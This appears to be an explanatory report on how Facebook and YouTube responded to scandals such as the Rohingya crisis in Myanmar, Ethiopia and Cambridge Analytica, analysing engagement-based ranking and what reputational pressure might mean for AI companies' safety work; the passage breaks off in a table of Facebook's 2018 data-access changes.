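# What social media scandals changed at the platforms, and what that predicts for AI companies

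## How a scandal can change a technology company

Between 2017 and 2021, Facebook and YouTube went through a series of public scandals. Facebook, the social network run by the company now called Meta, faced outrage over hate speech in Myanmar, over personal data that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had taken, and over internal research that a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed. YouTube, Google's video service, lost advertisers whose ads had run beside extremist videos. Each time, the company announced changes. A company responding to a scandal may rewrite its rules, hire people to enforce them, close off some data or add a setting without changing the software that picks what each user sees.

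### The channels of pressure

A critical news story harms a company only when people who read it withhold money, labor or permission. Meta told investors in its quarterly report for early 2026, under the heading "Unfavorable media coverage negatively affects our business", that bad publicity could shrink its user base and weaken advertisers' demand. It said it had experienced such effects "to varying degrees from time to time".

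Users can hurt a platform by leaving, but only if a great many go, and they need another service that has their friends or favorite channels. Meta (2026) counted 3.58 billion people using its apps on an average day in December 2025. Advertising brought in $196.2 billion that year, about $55 per daily user. At that average, losing a million users would cost Meta $55 million a year, less than 0.03 percent of its revenue. The company may also never learn why they left. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) explains that platforms judge a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with the rest. People who quit over press reports of harm to others or to democracy would leave both groups at about the same rate, so the experiment shows no difference.

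Advertisers can leave faster, since Meta's have no long-term commitments. In the summer of 2020, civil rights groups that thought Facebook was too lax about hate speech and false claims asked companies not to advertise there during July. About 1,000 of the platform's more than 9 million advertisers announced that they would join, according to Hsu and Lutz (2020), in *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?* The 100 biggest spenders cut their July spending by 12 percent. But *Facebook hate-speech boycott had little effect on revenue* (Axios, 2020) noted that most of Facebook's income came from small businesses, and Fortune (2020) reported that revenue for the quarter rose 22 percent to $21.5 billion. Revenue might have risen further without the boycott, so these figures do not prove that it cost Facebook nothing. They do suggest that advertisers must supply a large share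 of a platform's income, and stay away for more than a month, to force it to change.

Employees can object, resign or leak. Their leverage depends on how hard they are to replace, and Meta lists its ability to keep specialized engineers as one of the things it competes on. A leak can also start the scandal, as Haugen's did.

A falling share price threatens executives when shareholders can remove them. At Meta they cannot, because Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, controls a majority of the votes. A fall would still affect the company because it pays staff partly in shares. Share-based pay came to $20.4 billion in 2025, and staff who hold shares notice when the price drops.

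New laws can change a product, but they need a legislature willing to pass them and a regulator able to enforce them, and both take time. In November 2023 Meta began offering Europeans a paid subscription as the alternative to personalized advertising. The European Commission opened proceedings in March 2024 under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that covers the largest platforms, and ruled against the arrangement in April 2025. Meta appealed, but it also changed the product, making what it called significant modifications. It announced more in January 2026, over two years after it introduced the subscription.

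A lawsuit needs an injured plaintiff and evidence. In the United States, it must also fall outside Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs usually lose when they blame a platform for someone else's post, but they have a better chance when they blame the company's own conduct, such as a design choice or a misleading statement. By the spring of 2026, juries had found Meta liable in two trials over harm to young people.

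### How attention becomes revenue

An advertising-funded platform offers its service for free and sells advertising space in it. Its income is the number of advertisements shown multiplied by their average price. In 2025 Meta showed 12 percent more advertisements at a 9 percent higher average price, so its advertising revenue grew 22 percent. People who stay longer see more advertisements, so the company has a direct interest in keeping them on the platform.

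That interest is not enough for a computer to choose which post to show a particular person at a particular moment, because no one can trace next year's revenue back to a single post. Narayanan explains that clicks, comments and viewing time are different because the system can record whether the user reacted to each post it shows. Platforms therefore use these reactions, which they call engagement, as a stand-in for the larger goals. Engagement-based ranking means ordering a feed or a set of recommendations by predicted engagement.

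The software first narrows the available posts to some hundreds of candidates. For each one it predicts how likely this user is to like it, comment on it or share it, mostly from how similar users have treated similar posts. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, a number that the company's engineers have chosen, and adds up the results. Then it sorts the posts by score, with adjustments such as a limit on how many come from the same person. In symbols, a post's score is

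S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

where each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction and each w is its weight.

One invented post is a neighbor's photograph of her garden, and another is an angry rumor about a local school. A like has a weight of 1, a comment 2 and a share 10.

| Post | Like | Comment | Share | Score if a share counts 10 | Score if a share counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
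| Garden photograph | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| School rumor | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.18 |

The photograph scores 0.20 + 2 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.34. The rumor scores 0.05 + 2 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.63 and goes first, although the user is four times as likely to like the photograph. If the engineers cut the weight of a share from 10 to 1, the photograph goes first, and other posts that people like but seldom share also move up.

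Suppose the engineers don't change the weights and a moderator deletes the rumor. The photograph moves up, but the next rumor with the same predicted reactions still scores 0.63 and takes the place of the first. Anyone who writes for an audience can see which kind of post spreads and write more of it.

Real formulas have the same form, with many more terms. Li and Gao report in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) that X, formerly Twitter, published weights in 2023 of 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, and that in August 2026 it published a new set in which a reply counts 5. Facebook's 2018 measure, meaningful social interactions, was also a weighted sum. YouTube has ranked mainly by expected viewing time. Platforms often adjust such weights, as Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*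 (2023), and users have no easy way to notice.

What a platform chooses to maximize has a measurable effect on what its users see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed users with those they would have seen in chronological order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward political opponents (by 0.24). Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall but rated the political ones lower.

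### What it costs to change the ranking

In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users mostly chronological feeds. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a 2024 review by Cunningham, Pandey and other researchers from platforms and universities, reports that over the next three months these users spent on average 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram. That is a severe loss for a business that sells advertisements by the view. The share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources also rose, by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram, probably because the normal ranking had been pushing low-quality posts down.

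Smaller changes can benefit a platform in the long run. Facebook once removed several of those quality terms for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active, with about 0.4 percent more posts viewed, but after two years it was less active than other users. On that evidence, ranking for quality slightly reduces engagement at first and raises it later. Cunningham and colleagues report that most experiments at platforms run for a week or two, which is long enough to measure the early loss but not the later gain.

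A simulation by Li and Gao gives another reason for caution about reforms to the formula. They rebuilt X's ranking system and tested it on tweets from the 2024 US election. New weights did little to reduce the advantage that the formula gave to tweets linking to unreliable sites, and sometimes increased it. Such tweets get more of their engagement from one-click reactions. Among tweets with equal total engagement, replies made up 33 percent of it for the unreliable sources and 46 percent for the reliable ones. Because the formula adds up all engagement, likes and retweets can make up for missing replies whatever the weights. A different kind of rule, which held a tweet back until the system expected it to draw enough replies and quotations, did reduce the advantage. No live user saw the results, but they are a good reason to check whether harm fell when a platform announces new weights.

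### Four kinds of reform

Most of what platforms announce after a scandal concerns content moderation, deciding which user posts to remove, label, show less or deny advertising. Showing a post less can greatly reduce its reach. In one of Narayanan's simulations, a 10 percent cut in the chance that a user would see a post hardly changed its reach, while a 20 percent cut reduced its reach tenfold. But moderators can act only on posts, or classes of posts, that they have identified as a problem, and the ranking formula still scores everything else as before.

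Every case that follows sorts the company's changes into four kinds:

- Rules and staffing: what users may post, and the people and software that enforce it. Pushing down posts that moderators or classifiers have flagged belongs here.
- Limits on access to data: what outside developers, advertisers and researchers can obtain about users.
- Features and defaults: what the product lets people do and how it behaves if they change nothing, such as a time limit for teenagers or an optional feed in order of time.
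- The ranking objective itself: the quantity that engineers build the recommendation system to increase, including the weights in the formula.

A company that adds a chronological feed but keeps the engagement-ranked feed as the default has changed a feature. If it reduces the weight of shares in everyone's ranking, it has changed the objective, even if it announces the step as a safety measure. The distinction matters because a company can often pay for the first three kinds of change out of its budget, by hiring more moderators, reviewing developers more strictly or adding another menu. The fourth kind, a change to the objective, can reduce the time people spend on the service, and with it the revenue that pays for everything else.

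### Reputation-driven safety

AI companies also have a public image to lose, and some of their safety work depends on it. Reputation-driven safety means safety measures that a company takes because it fears losing users, customers, staff, investors or political goodwill. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that if its models develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, the result could be more "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", as *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reported. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the filing also lists the reputation of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks. The hopeful view is that such fears will make AI companies careful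 even where no law requires it. The social media platforms can be used to test that view, because they had the same fears and their scandals are old enough for the results to be known. The view gains support if bad publicity alone led Facebook or YouTube to make a lasting change to what its ranking system maximized. If bad publicity mostly produced new rules and new staff, which the company cut once attention moved on, then reputation is a weak basis for any safety measure that conflicts with the main source of income.

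### The cases

- 2017–2018: hate speech on Facebook and the violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar.
- 2017–2019: advertisers' withdrawals from YouTube.
- 2018: Cambridge Analytica and the data of up to 87 million Facebook users.
- 2021: Frances Haugen's disclosure of Facebook's internal research.
- 2022–2026: the platforms' withdrawal of earlier commitments.
- 2026: the judgments and settlement over harm to teenagers.

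## Facebook and the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar

Facebook reached Myanmar in 2011, when few people there had ever been online. By mid-2018 it had about 20 million users in the country, according to the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) that Facebook commissioned from BSR, a nonprofit consultancy. Most of them used the internet almost entirely through Facebook. The company had no office or staff in Myanmar.

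The Rohingya come from Rakhine State in western Myanmar. The authorities call them "Bengali" immigrants, and most have no citizenship. Violence in 2012 drove more than 140,000 people in Rakhine from their homes, most of them Rohingya. In the following years, Buddhist nationalist groups campaigned against Muslims, especially the Rohingya, and did much of it on Facebook.

### Warnings before 2017

Facebook had several years' notice of the danger in Myanmar. In *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, published in August 2018, Steve Stecklow of Reuters traced the warnings back to 2013. Researchers and people who worked in technology in Myanmar had delivered them in meetings with Facebook executives or in talks at the company's California headquarters. One of them, David Madden, who had founded a technology center in Yangon, told Facebook staff in 2015 that their platform could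 play the part in Myanmar that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. The year before, in July 2014, a false accusation of rape had spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two men.

Stecklow also reported that two of Facebook's reviewers spoke Burmese in early 2015. By mid-2018 there were about 60, most of them at a contractor's office in Kuala Lumpur. Reuters still found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images on the site that attacked the Rohingya or other Muslims. Some of this material was several years old.

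### The military campaign and the UN's findings

On August 25, 2017, a Rohingya armed group attacked a military base and up to 30 security posts, killing 12 members of the security forces. Within hours the army began what it called clearance operations in hundreds of villages. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (2018), which the UN Human Rights Council had set up to investigate abuses by the army and others, described mass killings, gang rapes and the burning of homes. It considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths to be conservative. Nearly 725,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh by August 2018.

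The mission held the army mainly responsible. Commanders had flown in troops and armed local men in the weeks before the attacks, so the mission concluded that they had planned the operations. It recommended that prosecutors investigate senior officers for genocide.

The UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar gave Facebook one paragraph of its main report. It wrote that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", and that the company's response had been "slow and ineffective", though better in recent months. The mission was careful about causation, saying that the extent to which Facebook posts "have led to real-world discrimination and violence must be independently and thoroughly examined". It also regretted that Facebook could not supply figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar, which the mission needed to judge the company's response.

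In March 2018, half a year before the report, the mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, used a stronger phrase that became better known. He told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar (Reuters, *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis*, 2018). He explained that it had added to the acrimony and conflict among the public. That is a claim about public feeling, and it is much weaker than saying that the killings would not have happened without Facebook.

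The mission's investigators reported a post that called for the murder of a human rights worker, and Facebook repeatedly failed to act on it, according to The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the UN Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018).

Investigators later learned more about how the army used Facebook. The UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which gathers evidence for prosecutions, studied 43 Facebook pages and 10,000 posts from the second half of 2017. It concluded in 2024 that coordinated hate campaigns were part of a strategy to dehumanize the Rohingya before and during the operations, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026). In November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. The ICJ's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) devotes eight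 paragraphs to a "Facebook military network". But the court can rule only on states, and Solomon complains in *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* (2026) that Meta has still not had to answer for its part.

There is now little doubt that the army used Facebook systematically. Nobody has measured how many soldiers or civilians acted differently because of what they read there, or how many readers came to the posts through Facebook's ranking rather than by following the pages.

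### What Facebook changed

On the day the mission released its report, Facebook admitted it had been "too slow to act", according to Opinio Juris' *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (2018). It also banned 20 people and organizations, including the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and the army's television network. It took down 52 pages and 18 accounts, some of which had posed as independent sources of news and opinion while spreading the army's messages. CyberScoop reported that almost 12 million people followed the removed pages and accounts.

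In November 2018 Facebook published BSR's assessment along with a list of the steps it had taken. Warofka (2018), a product policy manager at the company, wrote in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* that "we weren't doing enough" before 2018. The table sorts the main changes by kind.

| Change | Date | Kind of reform |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators delete misinformation that could contribute to violence; before, Facebook only showed misinformation less | July 2018 | Rules and staffing |
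| Facebook bans military leaders and removes their pages | August 2018 | Rules and staffing |
| The number of Burmese-speaking reviewers grows from 60 to 99 | August to November 2018 | Rules and staffing |
| Software finds more of the hate speech that Facebook acts on before any user reports it | Late 2017 to late 2018 | Rules and staffing |
| Software limits the reach of graphic violence and dehumanizing comments until a reviewer has looked at them | November 2018 | Rules and staffing |
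| New users can no longer choose menus in Zawgyi, an older way of encoding Burmese text that makes automatic detection harder | 2018 | Features and defaults |

Facebook also kept copies of the content it had removed, and by August 2020 it had begun giving them to the UN's investigators. Unlike most data reforms, this step expanded access to data.

Facebook increased its number of reviewers for Myanmar from two to 99, which was still about one for every 200,000 users there. The 99 were equal to about half a percent of the 20,000 people Facebook planned to have reviewing content worldwide by the end of 2018.

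The detection figures are harder to interpret. In the third quarter of 2018 Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar, and its systems had found 63 percent of them before a user complained, up from 13 percent in the last quarter of 2017. This was a real gain, because software that finds posts sooner can stop them sooner. But the percentage leaves out every hateful post that neither the software nor a user caught. If Facebook acts on 100 posts, 63 of which its software found, the rate is 63 percent whether it overlooks 900 others or none.

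Nothing in the table concerns the ranking objective, meaning what the news feed was built to increase. Facebook came closest with a plan to reduce the distribution of posts by people and pages in Myanmar whose material was "spammy or sensational". That could have made outrage less rewarding, but only for accounts that Facebook had already identified. None of BSR's 29 key recommendations concerned the ranking objective either. The closest was that Facebook should study how hate speech spread in Myanmar and act on what it learned. Facebook did change its ranking measure in 2018, when it introduced meaningful social interactions, but it did so worldwide and not in response to Myanmar.

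### Tests of the reforms

The army seized power in a coup in February 2021, and Facebook then banned it. The next month Global Witness, a campaign group, tested what Facebook recommended to people interested in the army. Its researchers opened a new account, searched for the army's Burmese name and "liked" the first result, a military fan page. Three of the first five pages Facebook then suggested had posts made after the coup that broke its rules, for example by inciting violence. Facebook replied that its teams were monitoring Myanmar in real time and acting on content that violated its policies. One account and five pages are too few to give a failure rate, but Facebook recommended the three pages after a single like, without the researchers searching for them.

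A year later Global Witness tested Facebook's review of advertisements, which takes place before they run. The group submitted eight paid advertisements in Burmese, using examples of hate speech against the Rohingya from the UN mission's own report. Facebook approved all eight, and Global Witness withdrew them before anyone could see them. Meta responded by listing its work since 2018, including its Burmese-speaking team, its ban on the army and its investment in software for the language. The sample was again small, and Facebook reviews advertisements separately from ordinary posts. But the test was about as easy as it could be, because UN investigators had published the examples more than three years earlier, in a report to which Facebook had publicly responded.

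In the latest and most thorough test, from August 2025 to July 2026, the local rights group Human Rights Myanmar collected 232 public Facebook posts that it judged hateful enough for international law to allow or require a state to restrict them. More than half were about the Rohingya. The group watched each post for a month without intervening, and 132 (57 percent) disappeared. It then reported the other 100 from ordinary accounts inside Myanmar. Facebook removed three, and about a dozen more after appeals. At the end, 84 of the 232 posts (36 percent) were still up.

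Facebook rejected many of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after the group sent them, and most of the appeals after exactly 156 hours. The reports it accepted showed no such pattern. The group suspects that complaints may have expired in a queue without anyone assessing them, though it could not rule out an innocent explanation such as batch processing.

These results are better for Facebook than those of the earlier tests, but they could be off in either direction. Some users may have deleted their own posts, so moderators may have removed fewer than 132. The group also chose posts it could find by searching, which may not be typical, and left out the most dangerous ones because it reported those at once. Nobody ran the same test in 2017 or 2019, and Meta loosened its hate-speech rules worldwide in 2025, so a poor result in 2026 might mean either that the 2018 reforms never worked well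 or that they worked and the company later weakened them.

Online hatred of the Rohingya has spread beyond Myanmar. In *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (New Mandala, 2026), Ashley Kinseth describes a surge of hate speech and intimidation in the Southeast Asian countries where Rohingya refugees now live.

### The argument about ranking

Amnesty International's *The social atrocity* (2022) argued that Facebook's algorithms had themselves promoted hatred of the Rohingya. Posts that dehumanize a minority provoke many reactions, so engagement-based ranking showed them to more people than their writers could have reached alone. Amnesty argued that the volume of these posts created a significant risk of real violence. Facebook had for years described itself as a neutral platform that malicious people misused and that it had failed to moderate well enough, as PBS News' *Amnesty report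 finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022) noted. On Facebook's account, the remedy is more moderators and better software. But if Amnesty is right, moderators were removing posts one at a time while the ranking rewarded people for writing more.

Meta replied that it supported efforts to hold Myanmar's army to account and had given data to UN investigators. It did not address the point about ranking.

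Research elsewhere makes it plausible that Facebook's ranking amplified the army's posts, but there is no measurement from Myanmar. One study found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed users angrier tweets than a chronological feed would have. To measure the effect in Myanmar, researchers would need to know who saw the army's posts in 2017 and how many of those views came from the ranking, and only Meta has those records. Human Rights Myanmar tried to measure amplification from outside in 2025 and 2026 but gave up after months because the platforms disclosed too little. A chronological feed might not have solved the problem. People who followed the army's disguised pages would still have seen their posts, and when Facebook tried mostly chronological feeds in 2020, users saw a larger share of content from untrustworthy sources.

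### The Rohingya lawsuit

A court could have forced Meta to open those records. In December 2021, a Rohingya refugee filed a class action in California seeking at least $150 billion, and a second woman later joined it. The plaintiffs blamed Facebook's design, alleging that an algorithm introduced in 2009 boosted posts that drew reactions, and that the resulting likes and comments taught users to write more posts like them. They also alleged that people in Myanmar could post in Burmese but had to use English menus to report a post.

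The plaintiffs lost in April 2026, when the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) that Section 230 barred their claims. Under the court's earlier decisions, choosing which users see which posts counts as publishing, even when an algorithm chooses and the user never asked for the posts. The harm came from what other people had written, so the plaintiffs were trying to hold Meta liable as a publisher, and calling Facebook a defective product did not change that. The judges also reasoned that Meta had not contributed to what made the posts unlawful, because the algorithm treated hatred of the Rohingya like any other material that drew a response.

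The complaint about English menus might have fared better, because in 2025 the same court had allowed a claim against Twitter over its system for reporting content. But the Rohingya plaintiffs forfeited the point by mentioning the menus only once in their opening brief and dropping it in their reply.

At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would give them a remedy, so no judge has examined whether the ranking did what they say. All three judges on the panel thought that their court had interpreted Section 230 too broadly. Two of them urged the full court to reconsider whether Section 230 should protect recommendations at all, and pointed to a 2024 ruling in which another appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech. The plaintiffs asked for a rehearing by the full court. Meta opposed the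 request in June 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*, and no decision had appeared by early December.

Young Rohingya in the refugee camps in Bangladesh also made a much smaller request, asking Facebook to fund a $1 million education project. Facebook declined in early 2021, telling them that it did not directly engage in philanthropy.

### Why Myanmar got any reform

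Money explains very little of what Facebook did about Myanmar. In late 2018 the company earned less than $3 per user per quarter in the Asia-Pacific region. At $3, its 20 million users in Myanmar would have brought in $240 million a year, about 0.4 percent of its revenue, and the true figure was surely much lower because Myanmar was among the region's poorest countries. A boycott by local advertisers would have cost Facebook almost nothing, and users had no comparable service to switch to.

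Myanmar most likely began to matter to Facebook once politicians and journalists in rich countries had made it part of their case against the company, and a small team could address much of the criticism. Facebook had heard much the same criticism in private from 2013 to 2015 and had done little about it. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the US Senate in April 2018, mainly about Cambridge Analytica, Senator Patrick Leahy asked him about Myanmar, and Zuckerberg promised to hire dozens more Burmese-speaking reviewers. Facebook banned the generals on the day the UN report came out.

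The scale of the killing may also have moved people at Facebook who had not taken the warnings seriously, and the timing would look much the same if it had. The company went further in 2021, when it banned the whole army after the coup, more than two years after the scandal over Myanmar. Concern for its reputation probably explains the timing of Facebook's initial action better than it explains everything the company did afterwards.

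### Ethiopia

War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020, two years after Facebook published its list of reforms for Myanmar. Facebook applied some of what it had learned in Myanmar to other countries. BSR had advised it to assess other risky countries and to adopt a human rights policy. Facebook released assessments for Sri Lanka, Indonesia and Cambodia in 2020 and adopted the policy in March 2021. It also hired reviewers for several Ethiopian languages. In November 2021 it reported that it had acted on 92,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia over six months and had found 98 percent of them before users did. Like the percentage for Myanmar, this one leaves out any hate speech that Facebook didn't act on.

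That same month a group of men followed Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, home from his university and shot him dead. Three weeks earlier, a viral Facebook post had identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to the rebels, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026). Some commenters complained that such posts only warned him, and they urged others to act quickly.

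In June 2022, three months after Facebook failed Global Witness's advertising test in Burmese, the group repeated it with 12 examples of hate speech in Amharic, Ethiopia's most widely used language. Facebook approved all 12. The group told Meta, which agreed that the advertisements should not have passed. About a week later Global Witness submitted two more, and Facebook approved those too. Internal documents that Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 suggest one reason was that Facebook focused most of its anti-misinformation work on the United States.

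Meareg's son Abrham, another Ethiopian named Fisseha Tekle, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights organization, sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022. They allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hatred during the war. They want the court to order Meta to demote violent material, hire more moderators and set up funds of about $2 billion for victims. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear the case, which was due back in court on November 12, 2026. Gathimba writes that the Kenyan government, which hopes for outsourcing jobs, has in effect taken Meta's side. But a Kenyan court does not have to apply Section 230, so it may have to decide whether the ranking itself helped to spread the hatred, a question the California case never reached.

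## Cambridge Analytica and the data of 87 million Facebook users

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The company belonged to the British SCL Group and had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Facebook soon estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people, most of them Americans. Only about 300,000 of them had used the app that collected the data.

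### How the data left Facebook

Facebook lets outside companies build apps that people log in to with their Facebook accounts. Until 2014, an app could collect data about the person who logged in and that person's Facebook friends, who might never have heard of the app. Friends could prevent this only on a separate page of app settings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2019), the US consumer-protection agency, later alleged that choosing the strictest options on the main privacy page did not prevent it.

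Researchers at the University of Cambridge had found that the public pages a person "liked" on Facebook could predict that person's scores on five personality traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism. Cambridge Analytica wanted such scores for American voters. In early 2014 SCL approached Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the university who already had a Facebook app. The FTC set out what they did next in its complaint against the consultancy, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019):

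1. In June 2014 Kogan's new company signed a contract with SCL. It would collect Facebook data in 11 US states, score people's personalities and match them to voter records.
2. Over the summer a survey firm paid Americans a few dollars each to answer questions and connect their Facebook accounts to the app. Half of them at first refused to connect. The partners then added a promise that the app would not download names or "any other identifiable information". In fact it took each person's Facebook ID, which leads straight to the profile.
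3. Between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans agreed. Through them the app also collected the names, birth dates, cities and likes of 50 to 65 million friends.
4. Kogan used the participants' answers and likes to train a model that predicted personality from likes alone. He could then score the friends, who had answered no questions.
5. The partners matched the scores to voter records, and by May 2015 Kogan had extended the work to the other 39 states and handed over the data he had used to train the model.

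Facebook estimated that the app may have collected the data of 87 million people, about 290 for each person who used it. Cambridge Analytica itself received data or scores for about 30 million American voters, according to the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020).

### The permission Facebook had already withdrawn

Before Kogan signed his contract, Facebook had already announced that it would end this kind of collection. On April 30, 2014, *The New Facebook Login and Graph API 2.0* (Spehar, 2014) told developers that people were "often surprised when a friend shares their information with an app". New apps lost access to friends' data immediately, but existing apps could keep it for another year. The FTC believed this was part of what made Kogan, who already had an app, such an attractive partner.

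A week after the announcement, Kogan asked Facebook for wider permissions that would last beyond May 2015. Facebook refused because the request would have broken its terms, but it let his app keep running until then. The app collected nearly all of its data during that period.

In December 2015, journalists reported on Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. Facebook removed Kogan's app and demanded that everyone who held the data delete it and certify the deletion. SCL's chief executive, Alexander Nix, did not sign his certificate until April 2017. Facebook began notifying affected users in April 2018, more than two years after it learned of the transfer.

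Facebook suspended the consultancy after hearing that some of the data had not been deleted. The announcement, *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook* (Grewal, 2018), said it was "completely false" to call this a data breach, since no one had broken into Facebook's systems and "everyone involved gave their consent". No one had broken in, but more than 99 percent of the people in the data had never used the app, and those who had used it had consented based on a false promise.

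The scandal therefore concerned a practice that Facebook had officially ended three years earlier, for its own reasons. But the FTC alleged that Facebook kept sharing friends' data with outside apps until at least June 2018.

### Did the targeting swing votes?

Many people came to believe that Cambridge Analytica had used psychological profiles to win the 2016 US election for Trump and the Brexit referendum for Leave. For that to be true, the profiles had to be accurate, and ads based on them had to change more votes than ordinary ads would have.

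The best evidence comes from the ICO, which examined 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, many of them seized under warrant. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, reported to Parliament in October 2020 that SCL had mostly used free, widely available software and standard methods. Its models had some success with people whose data had gone into building them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. That is a serious weakness, because only about one in a hundred of the voters Kogan scored had taken his survey.

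SCL claimed in its marketing to have over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans. Denham thought this was probably an exaggeration. A list from September 2015 included about 570 data points on Facebook likes and only ten on personality, for 30 million people. The company had bought much of its other data from commercial brokers. Internal messages showed that some employees doubted its methods and worried about what its leaders were claiming in public.

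The ICO was fairly clear that SCL could not have used the data Kogan gave it in the Brexit referendum, because the data covered registered voters in the United States. SCL had done a little work for the campaign group Leave.EU, but with a political party's membership list. Denham suspected that campaigns had used some of Kogan's data in the 2016 American election, but her staff could not determine which data had gone into which campaign.

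Ian Lucas, a former member of Parliament, objected to people who treated the letter as an acquittal. In *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions* (2020), he wrote that Denham had confirmed the use of unlawfully obtained Facebook data to support Trump. His claim was stronger than her wording, but he was right that she had not cleared the company. She described poor data practices that would probably have led to further penalties if the company had stayed in business. The British authorities also banned Nix from being a company director for seven years.

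There is good evidence that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica misused the data, but none that they changed an election. The ICO investigated how the company had processed data and whether someone else could do it again, and did not try to measure any effect on votes. A small effect is still possible and could matter in a close election.

Fear that the consultancy had decided an election probably made the scandal much bigger than a dispute about app permissions would have been. Reputational pressure depends on what people believe about a company and on who those people are, which helps explain why the far worse harm in Myanmar had put so little pressure on Facebook.

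### What the scandal cost Facebook in 2018

Facebook's shares closed at $185.09 on Friday, March 16, just before the story broke. They fell by nearly 20 percent, to a low of $149.02 later that month. On May 10, eight weeks after the scandal began, they passed their pre-scandal price, according to TheWrap's *What Scandal?*. By July 6 they had reached a record of $203.64, according to The Drum's *Facebook moves on from data scandal as stock reaches all-time high* (2018).

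Facebook's shares then lost 19 percent, or $119 billion, in a single day at the end of July, after the company warned that its revenue would grow more slowly. The scandal may have contributed to the slowdown. The finance chief, David Wehner, told investors that Facebook was giving users more choices about privacy, "which may have an impact on our revenue growth" (Fortune, 2018). But new European privacy rules had also just taken effect, and Wehner did not say how much of the slowdown came from either. The fall only took the share price back to its early May level, according to CBS News.

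Many users also changed how they used Facebook, at least for a while. Pew Research Center's *Americans are changing their relationship with Facebook* (2018) described a survey of US adults in late May and early June. Among Facebook users, 42 percent had taken a break of several weeks or more in the past year, and 26 percent had deleted the app from their phone, including 44 percent of those aged 18 to 29. More than half of all users had changed their privacy settings.

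These numbers make the damage to Facebook look worse than it was. Pew asked about the previous 12 months, but the scandal was less than three months old, and no earlier survey showed how many people take a break in an ordinary year. People who delete the app can also reinstall it or use the website. In a Reuters poll that spring, about half of Facebook's American users said they used the site as much as before, and another quarter said they used it more.

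By Facebook's own count, its daily users rose from 1.40 billion in December 2017 to 1.52 billion a year later, despite the scandal. In the United States and Canada, its most lucrative region, the number stayed flat for three quarters and then rose by a million, according to Fortune (2019). The scandal may have slowed growth there, but Facebook was also running out of new people to sign up, since about half the population of the two countries already used it every day.

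Advertisers stayed as well. Facebook's revenue rose 37 percent, from $40.6 billion in 2017 to $55.8 billion in 2018, and $55.0 billion of the 2018 total came from advertising. Facebook might have earned more without the scandal, but any lost business was too small to stand out in its annual results.

### What Facebook changed

Zuckerberg promised to investigate other apps that had held large amounts of user data. In early April 2018, *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2018) listed nine further changes. The table gives the main ones and changes from the following year.

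| Change | Date | Kind of reform |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook investigates apps that had access to large amounts of data | From March 2018 | Rules and staffing |
| Apps lose access to the guest lists of events and the member lists of groups | April 2018 | Limits on access to data |
| Apps need Facebook's approval to read posts and comments on pages | April 2018 | Limits on access to data |
| Apps can no longer ask for a user's religion, political views, relationship status or reading and viewing habits | April 2018 | Limits on access to data |
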